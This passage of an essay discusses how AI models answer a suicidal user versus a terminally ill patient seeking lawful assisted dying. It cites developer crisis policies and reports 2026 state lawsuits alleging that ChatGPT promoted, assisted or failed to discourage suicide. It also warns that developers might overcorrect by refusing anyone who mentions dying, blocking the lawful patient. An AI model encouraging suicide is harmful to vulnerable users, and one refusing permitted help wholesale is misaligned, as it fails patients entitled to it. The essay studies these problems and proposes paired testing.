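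A man who writes at two in the morning that he wants to die tonight, and asks how, needs a different response. He could act on the assistant's answer without a doctor being involved. The assistant should give him nothing that would help him act, however calmly he insists. It should ask whether he is in immediate danger, keep talking with him, and urge him to contact emergency services, a crisis line (988 in the United States) or someone who can be with him. Suicidal crises are often short, so delay can help him survive.

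The developers' published policies for a crisis are similar. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, models should be supportive, encourage the user to seek help and offer crisis resources, without changing the subject or leaving the conversation. Claude's constitution doesn't allow businesses that build products on Claude to stop it from directing users to emergency services when a life is at risk.

An assistant can't verify that someone is terminally ill, but under this approach it doesn't need to. A man in crisis who pretends to have cancer gets an explanation of the law and a letter to a doctor, who may be the person he needs to see. If the woman with cancer says she can't bear to wait and asks for a method, the assistant should respond as it would to the man in crisis. It should also urge her to call her medical team that night, because they may be able to relieve her pain.

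Whether assistants behave this way is now before the courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The attorneys general mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include ChatGPT promoting suicide, assisting with it or failing to discourage it.

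The Florida Attorney General's Office had sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings and alleging that "vulnerable people have been encouraged into suicide", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. California sued in November over deceptive safety claims and risks to the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

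OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all the allegations in the eight October suits may predate August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

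The October suits are mainly about what OpenAI told the public, so courts could decide them without ruling on how an assistant should answer someone in crisis. But the suits give developers much more reason to fear being too permissive than too strict. The states complain that ChatGPT helped too much or discouraged too little, whereas a dying patient whom an assistant turned away is unlikely to live long enough to sue. Developers could most easily respond by having their models refuse anyone who mentions wanting to die, but that would wrongly block the woman with cancer. To guard against this, they could test their models on pairs of cases, as *AgentAbstain* does, and count a pair as passed only if the model both helps with the lawful application and protects the person in crisis.
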